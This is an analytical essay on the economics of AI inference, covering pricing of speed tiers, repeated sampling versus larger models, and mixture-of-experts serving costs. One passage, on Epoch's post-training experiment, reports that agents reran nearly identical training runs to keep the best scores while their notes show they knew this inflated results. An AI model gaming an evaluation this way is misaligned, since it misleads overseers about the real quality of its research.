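OpenAI also guarantees less than Fast mode's best speed. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol reaches up to 750 tokens per second on Ultrafast, 14 times the standard speed, but gives no price. The standard speed must then be about 54 tokens per second, and Fast mode at its best would reach about 134. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* guarantees only that the model will exceed 80 tokens per second 99 percent of the time. A customer who got exactly 80 would pay double for one and a half times the speed, an elasticity of 1.7. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Fast mode* offers no speed guarantee. If a customer's traffic grows too quickly,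 OpenAI may run some Fast requests at standard speed, though it then charges the standard price.

Anthropic's multiple looks more plausible. Er compares Sol Ultrafast's 750 tokens per second with speeds from Artificial Analysis and finds it five times as fast as Opus 4.8 in fast mode, so Opus 4.8 would run at about 150 tokens per second in that mode. That would be 2.5 times a standard speed of 60, and large models often run at about 60.

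The premium also applies to input tokens, the text the model reads, even though the faster tiers mainly speed up writing. Anthropic's *Fast mode* explains that the gain is in output tokens per second, not in the wait for the first token. Research agents read far more than they write. Suppose an agent sends GPT-6 Astra a history of 140,000 tokens and gets 1,000 tokens back. OpenAI has stored the whole history from earlier requests, so it charges the reduced rate for cached input. At standard prices the history costs 14 cents and the answer 5 cents. On Ultrafast the total rises from 19 cents to $1.14, and almost three quarters of the increase is for the history.

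For the same reason, the posted premium can understate how much more it costs to generate a token quickly. If the standard prices in this example matched OpenAI's costs, and handling the history cost no more on Ultrafast, OpenAI could charge six times the standard price and still break even if output tokens cost 20 times as much to produce. That implies an elasticity of 1.4, about the same as in the SemiAnalysis configuration, though both assumptions are rough.

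Anthropic makes it expensive for buyers to speed up only the urgent steps of a long task, because its fast and standard modes keep separate caches. A user who turns on fast mode in the middle of a conversation pays the full fast price to have the whole history read again. At $8 per million input tokens, rereading 140,000 tokens of history on Opus 5.5 costs $1.12, the same as 28,000 tokens of fast output.

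A model can also finish a task sooner by writing fewer tokens. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra set new highs on professional and scientific benchmarks at less than a third of its predecessor's cost per task, although the price per output token fell by only a fifth. Cheaper cached input explains some of the difference, but the new model also writes fewer tokens. Some early testers complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops, which a premium tier would have sped up but not prevented.

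### Discounts for waiting

Customers who can wait pay less than the standard price. OpenAI charges half price for batch work. For background requests to GPT-6.2 Astra, it takes 30 percent off if the customer allows two hours, or 40 percent off for eight hours. OpenAI is phasing out Flex, an older half-price tier.

These discounts don't fit on the same curve as the faster tiers, because they depend on when the answer arrives, not on how fast the model writes it. OpenAI can hold a request until chips are free, then run it at any speed that meets the deadline. Presumably this lets the company use chips that would otherwise be idle and group requests into large batches. Buyers get most of the discount by accepting a wait of two hours. Much of the saving therefore seems to come from avoiding short peaks in demand.

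For research, the discounts are more useful for many independent attempts than for one long chain of reasoning. A hundred attempts can be sent at once and all come back within two hours, at 70 percent of the price. A hundred sequential steps, each sent as a separate background request, could take up to 200 hours. Most answers would probably arrive well before the two-hour deadline, but the buyer couldn't count on it.

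From March 2027, a million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra will cost $20 in a batch and $240 on Ultrafast. A buyer with independent problems to solve could work through twelve times as many for the same money by waiting for batch results.

### How much is a faster token worth?

Prices might also show how much buyers value speed. Erdil assumes that the value of a token to a representative customer is proportional to s^α, where s is the speed at which it arrives. Tokens at different speeds are perfect substitutes, so with α = 1, one token at 100 tokens per second is worth two at 50. The customer gets the most for each dollar at the speed that maximizes

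s^α / (price per token)

and competition should push all providers to serve their models at that speed. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero shows that α then equals the elasticity of the price at the chosen speed. If providers settle where another 1 percent of speed would add 3 percent to the price, α is 3.

Erdil compared the speeds and prices that providers of open models offered in 2024 with the cost curves from the hardware model, and found that an α of about 3 made them consistent. A token that arrives twice as fast would then be worth eight times as much. Erdil gives α as 3 in the text but as 4 in the caption of the table of economical speeds for H100s. An α of 4 would make the faster token worth sixteen times as much.

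Both values seem too high for buyers in general. The estimate depends on the slope of a modeled cost curve, and the slope rises sharply near the maximum speed. If the model puts the maximum too low, real providers will seem to be operating on the steep part of the curve, and their customers will seem to care more about speed than they do. One sign of this problem is that the leading provider's offer for Llama 3 70B was better than anything on the model's curve without speculative decoding, so Erdil had to assume that the provider used it.

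The current price lists provide another test. A buyer with exponent α should prefer a faster tier to the standard one whenever α is greater than the tier's premium elasticity. On GPT-6 Astra, taking the advertised speeds at face value, this gives three groups:

- Below 0.76, the buyer chooses standard speed.
- Between 0.76 and 0.94, the buyer chooses Fast mode.
- Above 0.94, the buyer chooses Ultrafast, which costs three times as much as Fast mode for 3.2 times the speed.

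Buyers evidently differ in how much they value speed, and the same buyer may value it highly for one task and hardly at all for another. With an α of 3, Ultrafast would give 85 times as much value per dollar as standard service, and no one who could get it would buy anything else. OpenAI still sells standard, background and batch service for its newest models. Limited access to Ultrafast explains some of that, but not why anyone would choose to wait hours for a 40 percent discount.

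### People at a screen

Much of the demand for speed comes from people who are waiting for an answer. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and rapid changes to code, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks. OpenAI recommends its Fast mode for applications that respond to users and advises against using it for large batch jobs.

People who have to wait for a model's output pay for speed because their time is expensive. At 54 tokens per second, GPT-6 Astra takes about 5.1 hours to write a million tokens. If an engineer whose time costs $100 an hour has to wait for all of them, the wait costs about $510.

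| Tier | Hours of waiting | Cost of waiting | Cost of tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.1 | $514 | $50 | $564 |
| Fast | 2.1 | $206 | $100 | $306 |
| Ultrafast | 0.6 | $64 | $300 | $364 |

This calculation uses the advertised multiples and leaves out input tokens. The engineer's time costs ten times as much as the standard tokens, so Fast mode is clearly worth buying. It is worthwhile for anyone whose time is worth more than about $16 an hour, while moving from Fast mode to Ultrafast is worthwhile only above about $141 an hour. Such a buyer doesn't have one fixed α, because once the wait is short, most of the total is the price of tokens and more speed is worth little.

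Delays by an unattended research agent waste no one's wages, but they can leave other resources idle. If a server with eight H100s sits idle while it waits for the agent, at $2 an hour for each chip, the delay costs $16 an hour and Fast mode just about breaks even. If nothing is idle, the only benefit of speed is an earlier result. That may be worth a great deal to a company racing its competitors, but what engineers and customer-service departments pay for speed is poor evidence of how much.

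OpenAI uses Ultrafast in its own research. Its staff often run experiments overnight and read the results in the morning, and the company expects the faster tier to allow several rounds in one working day. This is better evidence about the value of speed in research than a shop's use of a chatbot would be. But it still describes people waiting for a model, and OpenAI gives no figure for how much more research gets done.

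### From prices to costs

Unless a company is selling at a loss, the price of a tier is an upper limit on the average cost of serving it. OpenAI's total cost of answering Ultrafast requests is therefore probably no more than what customers pay for their input and output together. The price multiple sets no such limit on the cost multiple, because the company can take different margins on different tiers. If the markup is the price divided by the cost, then

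cost multiple = price multiple × (standard markup / fast markup)

Suppose OpenAI charges twice its costs for standard service but sells Ultrafast at cost. The sixfold price would then mean a twelvefold cost, and the elasticity of cost would be 1.2 instead of 0.86. If the markups were reversed, the cost would be only three times as high and the elasticity would be 0.53. For Fast mode, the same assumptions give an elasticity between 0 and 1.5. Erdil found that providers of open models in 2024 charged less than twice the rental cost of their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have no direct competitors selling the same models, so their markups could be larger and differ more between tiers.

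Promotions make the prices even harder to interpret. Ultrafast on GPT-6.2 will double in price on a date OpenAI fixed months in advance, but the cost of serving it probably won't double that day. The three-times price may be below cost to attract customers. Standard prices can be promotional too. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol at $30 per million output tokens and later cut it to a promotional $20, so Fast mode at $40 was twice the promotional price but only a third more than the original one.

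The fall in Anthropic's premium from six to two also has more than one possible explanation. Better software may have made speed much cheaper to provide, as multi-token prediction did for DeepSeek R1. Or Anthropic may have set a high price at first because it had little capacity for fast service, and lowered it when it had more. A developer running its own chips would draw very different conclusions from these two explanations, but can't tell from prices alone which is correct.

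Capacity is still short in places. Anthropic has a waitlist for fast mode on Opus 5 and limits fast requests separately from standard ones. OpenAI chose customers for its Ultrafast preview based on their workloads and the available capacity, according to its *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*. In November 2026, it extended Ultrafast to subscribers who pay $200 a month, but only for GPT-6.2 Sol. Subscribers who pay $500 a month can also use it with GPT-6.2 Astra.

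When a seller rations a service like this, some people who would pay the price can't buy it, so the price is lower than what the next buyer would pay. If a customer chooses Fast mode on GPT-6 Astra, the extra speed is worth at least $50 per million output tokens to them, plus the premium on the input. If they could have bought it and didn't, it is worth less than that to them. We can't infer an upper limit for customers on a waitlist, because they haven't had the chance to buy.

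A research group that buys its inference from outside can use the posted prices directly, whatever the seller's costs and margins are. If Ultrafast costs six times as much per token, the group gives up six standard tokens for each fast one, and it only needs to check the actual speed. For a developer that runs its own chips, the rate is the number of standard tokens that the same chips could have produced in place of each fast one. The measurements on open models are a better guide to that number than posted prices, and most of them suggest that the developer gives up more tokens for speed than its customers do.

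## When can many runs of a small model replace a larger one?

A developer can also spend its budget on a larger model. In November 2026, OpenAI charged $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 for the next model down, GPT-6.2 Sol, with the same ratio for input. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so the fourfold price difference is the best guide to what a buyer currently pays for size. The difference is much larger when cheaper models are included. In the half-price Flex tier, which has slightly older models, a million output tokens cost $25 from GPT-6 Astra, $5 from GPT-6.1 Sol, $2.50 from GPT-6.1 Terra and 25 cents from GPT-6 Luna. One answer from the most expensive of these models costs as much as a hundred answers of the same length from the cheapest.

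If someone can check the answers, the buyer can have a cheap model try the same problem many times and keep a correct answer. Researchers call this repeated sampling.

### How repeated runs add up

If one run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds in 20 percent of runs has a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once in four runs. If Sol had that success rate and both models used the same number of tokens per run, Astra would have to succeed in more than 59 percent of runs to be worth four times the price.

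Long tasks favor the stronger model. Suppose every step of a task must be correct, and the weaker model gets each step right 95 percent of the time and the stronger one 99 percent. The last column of the table shows how many runs the weaker model needs to match one run of the stronger model, if a perfect checker tests each finished run.

| Steps in the task | Success at 95% per step | Success at 99% per step | Runs of the weaker model needed |
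|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 3 |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 4 |
| 50 | 8% | 60% | 12 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 77 |
| 200 | 0.004% | 13% | about 4,100 |

If the stronger model costs four times as much, the weaker model is better value for tasks of up to about 20 steps, and the stronger one for longer tasks. Real agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, so their success rates probably fall less steeply with task length than this estimate implies.

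Checking every step would let the weaker model outperform the stronger model working without checks. Suppose the weaker model is told after each step whether the step was right, and gets one more try if it wasn't. It then gets through 99.75 percent of steps and finishes 88 percent of the 50-step tasks, for about 5 percent more work than a single run.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that p is above zero, that runs fail independently, and that someone can pick out the correct answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated sampling by having two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, try each problem in several math and programming sets 10,000 times. They also had DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a cheap open model, make 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems from open-source software. The model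 solved 15.9 percent of the issues with one attempt and produced at least one correct solution for 56 percent with 250. The best system of the time solved 43 percent in a single attempt.

If p is zero, more runs don't help. Brown and colleagues also tested eight models from the Pythia family on competitive programming problems, and none solved any in 10,000 attempts. They suspect the Pythia models had seen too little code in training.

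The chance of success can also be zero because each run is too short. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed the attack with a limit of fewer than 30 million tokens, so ten separate runs of 3 million tokens would not have replaced one run of 30 million. On the institute's cybersecurity tasks and a set of software tasks, the number of tokens needed for a solution rose almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take.

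Runs of the same model also tend to fail together, because the same problems are hard for it every time. If all the issues in SWE-bench Lite had been equally hard for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, five attempts would have solved 58 percent of them. In fact, five attempts solved 30 percent, and even 250 didn't quite reach 58. Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, c, usually follows a curve of the form

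c ≈ exp(a k^b)

where a and b are negative. A curve of this kind through the DeepSeek results for 1 and 250 attempts would reach 90 percent only after hundreds of thousands of attempts. That is far outside the range they tested, but it shows how slowly the last problems give way.

The last assumption is often the hardest to satisfy. On a set of competition math problems, the smaller Llama model solved 82.9 percent at least once in 100 attempts and 98.4 percent in 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to select the right answer without knowing it, either by taking the most common answer, which discards the correct one when it is rare, or by having another model score the solutions. The best of these methods got only 40.5 percent of the problems right with 100 attempts and 41.4 percent with 10,000.

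An imperfect checker also limits what repeated sampling can achieve. Suppose a checker passes every correct solution and 5 percent of wrong ones, and the developer keeps the first solution that passes. On the 50-step task, only about 63 percent of the weaker model's accepted solutions would be correct, however many runs it made, compared with 97 percent for the stronger model. Software tests do pass some wrong solutions and fail some correct ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In the programming set, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that were supposed to be correct.

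Newer models still depend heavily on feedback to benefit from repeated attempts. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let six models from 2025 and 2026 submit answers repeatedly within one long run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting added 25 points to the score when the models were told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they weren't. Even the 9-point gain is inflated, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct.

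McFadyen and colleagues also found that splitting a budget among parallel runs worked best on self-contained questions and worst on tasks in an environment that keeps the agent's changes, such as a code repository. Most research by AI agents consists of tasks like these, where a new run presumably has to redo much of what an earlier one built or learned.

In AI research, checking an idea often requires a training run. Testing a hundred ideas can take up to a hundred times as much experiment compute as testing one, so the research may need a lot of compute even if each run of the model uses little. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also points out that the recent evidence of progress comes from narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

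### Small and large models at equal cost

Brown and colleagues compared the two Llama models at equal amounts of computation, so the smaller one got about nine attempts for each attempt by the larger. The smaller model solved more problems at every budget on all three math sets in the comparison, but the larger model was almost always the better choice for competitive programming.

They also noticed that the curves for models from the same family differ mainly by a sideways shift when the number of attempts is on a logarithmic scale. To reach any given target, a smaller model therefore needs roughly the same multiple of the larger model's attempts. For the two Llama models, the multiple was evidently below nine in math and above nine in programming.

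In the same study, five attempts by DeepSeek-Coder-V2 at every issue in SWE-bench Lite cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6 percent of the issues, while one attempt at each by OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24 percent. But the comparison relied on the benchmark's own tests to identify DeepSeek's correct attempts, and a programmer fixing a new bug may have no such tests.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared a model from Google's PaLM 2 family with a model about 14 times as large, which answered each question once. They trained one version of the smaller model to revise its own answers, and trained a verifier to judge each step of a solution without knowing the correct answer. They then sorted 500 competition math questions into five levels of difficulty and chose the best method for the smaller model at each level.

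The paper is best known for showing that the smaller model could win this contest. However, Snell and colleagues counted training compute as well as inference. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, three times as many as inference. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one can use

M + 3(M − 1) / R

times its normal inference compute for the same total cost, where R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number used in training. They tested three values of R. With M = 14, the smaller model gets about 258 times its normal inference when R is 0.16, 63 times when R is 0.79, and 16 times when R is 22.

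A developer that already has both models has already spent the training compute, so only the factor of 14 counts in the smaller model's favor. The nearest case in the experiment is R = 22, where the larger model did better on the harder questions and the smaller one kept its advantage only on easy ones. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little at any budget. The result is therefore less favorable to using small models when dividing an inference budget than the paper's title suggests.

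Many short runs can still be worthwhile when time is limited. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that one long run of a 32-billion-parameter model used fewer tokens than many short runs with a majority vote. But the short runs could reach the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster because they ran in parallel.

More recently, *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) compared two sibling models on whole coding tasks. GLM-4.7, with 355 billion parameters, and GLM-4.7-Flash, with 30 billion, each made one attempt at each of 500 software issues. The last column of the table uses the formula for independent runs to estimate how many attempts the small model would need to match the large one.

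| Time an experienced engineer would need | Small model solves | Large model solves | Runs of the small model needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 62% | 77% | 1.5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 36% | 68% | 2.6 |
| Over 1 hour | 2% | 36% | 22 |

The large model used about 5.5 GPU-hours per task. Judging by Zhou and colleagues' totals, the small one used a little under one GPU-hour, if it ran on a single GPU, so one run of the large model used about as much compute as six runs of the small one. At that ratio, the small model looks like the better use of compute for tasks of up to an hour, and the large one for longer tasks.

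This calculation favors the small model, because it treats all issues in the same row as equally hard and assumes a perfect checker. The figure of 22 is also very uncertain, because the hardest group had only 45 tasks and the small model solved about one of them. Still, the required number of runs rises so steeply with difficulty that the conclusion for long tasks seems fairly safe. Zhou and colleagues propose dividing the work between the two models.

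### Tokens per task

A stronger model may need fewer tokens to do the same job, so its higher price per token can overstate how much more it costs to use. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), switching an agent from a small model to a large one raised its success rate by 17 to 27 points on 40 tasks. The large model used so few tokens that it would have cost no more per task than the small one if their token prices had been equal. Its tokens were actually more than five times as expensive, so it cost about three cents more per task.

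Stronger models don't always use fewer tokens, though. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, Claude Opus 4.6 used 114,000 tokens per run and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 used 142,000. But Gemini 3.1 Pro used 227,000, almost three times as many as Gemini 3 Flash, and cost ten times as much per run. If Astra used about 20% fewer tokens than Sol, as Opus did compared with Sonnet, one Astra run would cost as much as 3.2 Sol runs instead of four.

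*Claw-Eval* also reports the cost per task that a model solves in all three trials. This is $0.31 for Gemini 3 Flash and almost nine times as much, $2.67, for Opus 4.6. But Opus solved 71 percent of the tasks in all three trials, compared with 48 percent for Flash. For a developer that needs the tasks Flash didn't solve reliably, using Flash would cost more per task than its average, and Flash may not be able to solve them at all.

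Differences in score between models can be small on AI research tasks. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested several models on a range of AI research and development tasks and took the best of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.790, at about $90 per task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50 per task, so five of its runs cost less than one Opus run. These costs leave out discounts for cached input. Two other models cost about $4 per task but scored lower.

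These models come from different developers, and their prices depend on much more than size. On an exam of professional tasks in 55 fields, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 11.4 points at about a quarter of the estimated cost. Such a comparison can help a buyer choose a model, but it is little help to a developer deciding whether to make its own model larger.

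McFadyen and colleagues' comparison of successive generations is also indirect, since newer models differ in training as well as size. On most of the benchmarks, newer models solved tasks that older ones could not, and were more reliable. Savings in tokens were less consistent. Repeated sampling is worst at replacing the ability to solve new tasks, because extra runs of the older model help only with tasks it can already sometimes solve.

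### A research problem that spending did not solve

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI in which agents had ample resources but fell far short of human researchers. The task was to invent a method of post-training, the further training a model gets after learning to predict text. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent's model had seen the paper on that method.

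On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Epoch put the figure at 15 percent after adjusting for time and excluding gains from repeating runs. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents also reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. This repeated sampling produced no research, and the agents' notes show they knew it would inflate the results. If the noise follows a bell curve, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above its true level. When the measure of success is noisy, a larger budget can therefore raise the best score without any real improvement.

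Newer models didn't fully solve the problem either, even though they had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the published method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Even with the right idea, the models evidently had trouble carrying it out.

Epoch tested only one task, and didn't test how the results changed with the budget or compare a small model with a larger one from the same family, so the experiment doesn't show that a larger model would have succeeded. It does show that thousands of dollars' worth of experiments can't make up for some missing abilities. Owen and Bye expect this to change, since recent models do far better on the task than models from a year earlier would have.

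### How much more productive is a larger model?

The size exponent κ measures how strongly research productivity depends on model size. If one instance's productivity is proportional to N^κ, where N is the number of parameters, then a 1 percent increase in size raises productivity by about κ percent. With κ = 0.5, a model four times as large would be twice as productive.

For models that use all their parameters for every token, the price per token is roughly proportional to size. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) found that a proportional rule came within 6 percent of advertised prices. If extra copies of the smaller model lose nothing by working in parallel, a developer paying such prices breaks even at κ = 1. Any such loss lowers the break-even point and favors the larger model. Mixture-of-experts models can be much cheaper to run than their total size suggests, which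 lowers the break-even point further.

The comparisons of repeated runs give a rough measure of κ. If the small model needs r runs to match one run of the large model, then

κ = ln(r) / ln(size ratio)

For the two GLM models, this gives a κ of 0.2 on the easiest tasks, 0.4 on the middle group and 1.25 on the hardest. For the two Llama models, κ was below 1 in math and above 1 in competitive programming. A model's advantage therefore varies too much between tasks for a single κ to describe it. Research includes plenty of routine work with a low κ, but also some problems for which κ may be very high because small models can't solve them at all.

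There is less evidence for research itself. On KernelGen, OpenAI's test of AI research skills, about 3.7 independent runs of the smallest GPT-5.6 model would match one run of the largest, if the scores are success rates and a perfect checker is available. The smallest model's price per token is a fifth of the largest's, so those runs would be slightly cheaper in total. Using price as a proxy for size, κ is about 0.8.

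Another estimate comes from Tom Davidson's model of how quickly AI could speed up its own development, which assumes that ten times as much effective training compute makes researchers' progress four times as fast. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computation. Davidson bases the assumption on how much recent gains in capability have raised productivity. A second calculation, based on a survey of researchers at AI companies and an estimate of how much compute separates weaker from stronger human experts, gave a speedup of only 2.2 times.

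Estimating κ from these figures requires a further assumption about how the developer uses the compute. If it increases model size and training data equally, ten times the compute makes each of them about 3.2 times as large. Davidson's fourfold speedup then implies a κ of about 1.2, and the 2.2-fold speedup implies about 0.7. Both estimates overstate the effect of size, because some of the gains come from more data. If the extra effective compute came from better algorithms, the model might not need to be any larger, and we couldn't use the figures to estimate κ.

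Davidson also assumes that each further gain in capability speeds up research by the same proportion, even beyond the human range. The true return could be higher there, because the first system to surpass every human researcher might easily find many ideas that nobody could have reached before. A survey comparing average researchers with excellent ones can't measure that effect.

None of this evidence comes from an experiment that varied only model size and measured how much real research the model produced. The κ estimates of 0.7 and 1.2 also fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. If a model ten times as large costs ten times as much to run, and copies lose nothing by working in parallel, switching to the larger model would halve research per dollar if κ is 0.7 and raise it by about 60 percent if κ is 1.2.

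## Does mixture-of-experts design make large models cheap to run?

Many of the largest current models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. Their cost per token therefore doesn't have to rise in proportion to their size. But the chips still have to store the parameters a token doesn't use, and usually have to read them too, so a developer can't keep adding parameters and still run as many copies as before.

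### How the router works

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which relates the current token to earlier ones, and a feed-forward part, which normally holds most of the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, many separate networks called experts take the place of the feed-forward part, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) writes the output of such a layer as

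y = Σ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h)

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the current token, Eᵢ is one expert, and gᵢ is the weight the router gives to that expert's result. The sum covers only the k experts with the highest scores.

Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 896 experts in almost every layer. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), the router computes a score for each expert, adds a correction that favours experts that have received too few tokens, and picks the 16 with the highest totals. It then weights their outputs by the original scores, so the correction affects only which experts are picked. Two "shared" experts also process every token.

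DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active (used for any one token). In 58 of its 61 layers, a router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, so the experts across those 58 layers hold 654 billion. A token uses about 20 billion of those, plus 17 billion in the attention parts, shared experts and other components that every token passes through. At two operations per active parameter, a token takes 74 billion operations. A dense model of the same total size, which uses all its parameters for every token, would take 18 times as many. But even at 8-bit precision, DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes, more than eight H100s can hold.

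*MoRE* (2026), a paper on router design, notes a trend towards using more, smaller experts and activating a smaller share of them. The table lists some designs, and its expert counts exclude shared experts. The figures for K3 are from Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, and those for Mistral's latest model are from Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026).

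| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts per token | Total ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 2024 | 141 billion | 39 billion | 2 of 8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 8 of 256 | 18 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 8 of 384 | 33 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 16 of 896 | 27 |
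| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | | 20 |

Between K2 and K3, Moonshot increased the active parameters slightly faster than the total. The developers of the Korean model A.X K2 increased only the total. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes raising the number of experts from 192 to 256, which added roughly 170 billion parameters, while keeping the active parameters at 33 billion.

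### How many copies share the weights

The chips have to read an expert only if at least one instance in the batch needs it. Let S be the number of experts divided by the number active for each token. If the router chose experts independently and with equal probability, one instance would leave a given expert unused with probability 1 − 1/S, and all b instances would do so with probability (1 − 1/S)^b. The expected share of experts that the chips read at each step is therefore, in Erdil's formula,

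1 − (1 − 1/S)^b

For DeepSeek-V3, S is 32, so one instance needs 3 percent of the experts, 32 instances need 64 percent and 128 need 98 percent. For Kimi K3, S is 56, so 128 instances need about 90 percent.

The next table uses this to compare DeepSeek-V3's cost per token with that of two hypothetical dense models, one with the same number of active parameters and one with the same total. The calculation assumes 8-bit weights and H100s at $2 an hour, and leaves out caches and communication.

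| Instances sharing the weights | DeepSeek-V3, per million tokens | Dense, 37 billion | Dense, 671 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.23 | $6.23 | $113 |
| 8 | $3.44 | $0.78 | $14.10 |
| 32 | $2.28 | $0.20 | $3.53 |
| 128 | $0.87 | $0.05 | $0.88 |
| 512 | $0.22 | $0.02 | $0.37 |
| 5,500 | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.37 |

With one instance, DeepSeek-V3 costs the same to run as the small dense model, because the chips read only the experts that instance needs. With 128 instances, the chips read nearly all the experts, so DeepSeek-V3 costs almost as much as a dense model of the same total size. Its cost falls back to the small model's only when thousands of instances share each read of the weights. Its critical batch size is a dense model's multiplied by the ratio of total to active parameters, or about 5,500 (300 × 18).

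Sparse models are cheapest per token when very many copies run together, so a developer who uses smaller batches to get more speed loses much of the saving. Cutting the batch from 5,500 to 128 multiplies DeepSeek-V3's cost per token by 42, compared with only 2.4 for either dense model.

Erdil's full model, which includes communication, gives similar results. At the economical speeds, DeepSeek-V3 costs four times as much per token as the dense Llama 3 70B, although it needs only about half as much arithmetic. Its 247 instances share 54 H100s, while 136 instances of Llama 3 70B share 7. If we count only the arithmetic for tokens that end up in the text, DeepSeek-V3 uses about 2 percent of its chips' arithmetic capacity, compared with about 15 percent for Llama 3 70B. DeepSeek-V3 is still slightly cheaper than Llama 3.1 405B, and almost twice as fast.

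Sparsity helps a single instance run at the highest possible speed because the chips have fewer parameters to read. But it may reduce the benefit of speculative decoding. When the large model checks five guessed tokens at once, each token can need different experts. If the router chose experts independently for each token, the chips would read 113 billion parameters instead of 37 billion, about three times as many, to produce the 3.4 tokens in the earlier example. If reading parameters were the only delay, most of the gain from speculative decoding would disappear. In practice, neighboring tokens probably share some experts, and speculative decoding also saves communication time. Patel and colleagues measured large savings for DeepSeek R1, which has the same design as V3, so speculative decoding can still be well worth using with sparse models.

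The assumption that tokens choose experts independently matters for research too. Erdil points out that shared experts violate it, since every token uses them. Copies working on the same code or problem might also tend to use the same experts. The chips would then read less, but some experts would be overloaded.

Sparsity matters less when histories are long, because experts replace only the feed-forward part of each layer. For an agent with 140,000 tokens of history, the attention mechanism matters more than the number of experts. At that length, Erdil's formula gives 2.2 trillion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3's attention, thirty times the 74 billion for its weights. Reading the cache costs about $1.40 per million tokens, no matter how many instances share the weights.

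Newer models need less computation and less cache for long histories. *Tokenomics, behind the scenes*, an article from the inference provider Umans, cites DeepSeek's figures that with a million tokens of history, V4 needs 27 percent of the operations per token and 10 percent of the cache that the previous generation needed. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers use a form of attention whose stored data doesn't grow with the text. As the cost of long histories falls, the cost of reading the experts becomes important again.

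### Spreading experts over many chips

A developer can split a sparse model by putting whole experts on different chips, which is called expert parallelism. Each chip holds 112 experts per layer if Kimi K3 is split across 8 chips, or 28 if it is split across 32. In every layer, the chips send each token's vector to the chips that hold its chosen experts. Those experts process the vector, and the chips send the results back and combine them before the next layer can start.

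Erdil finds that this sends far less data between chips than splitting every matrix across all of them. Each token's vector goes to at most as many chips as the token has active experts. Once there are more chips than that, adding chips barely increases the amount of data, although some of it may have to travel over slower links. For DeepSeek-V3 at 16-bit precision, the traffic is at most about 13 megabytes per token over all layers. Kimi K3 uses twice as many experts per token, but it first compresses each vector to half its width, so it sends no more data per layer than DeepSeek-V3.

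DeepSeek-V3 also limited how many servers each token's experts could be on. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops that limit and uses a redesigned way of splitting the work.

Every layer still has to wait for the slowest chip. With 247 instances, each DeepSeek-V3 expert gets about eight tokens per step on average, but some get none and others get many more. Small groups of tokens also use the chips inefficiently. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), an Amazon study of training, warns that treating the experts' work as one large multiplication can overstate efficiency up to tenfold.

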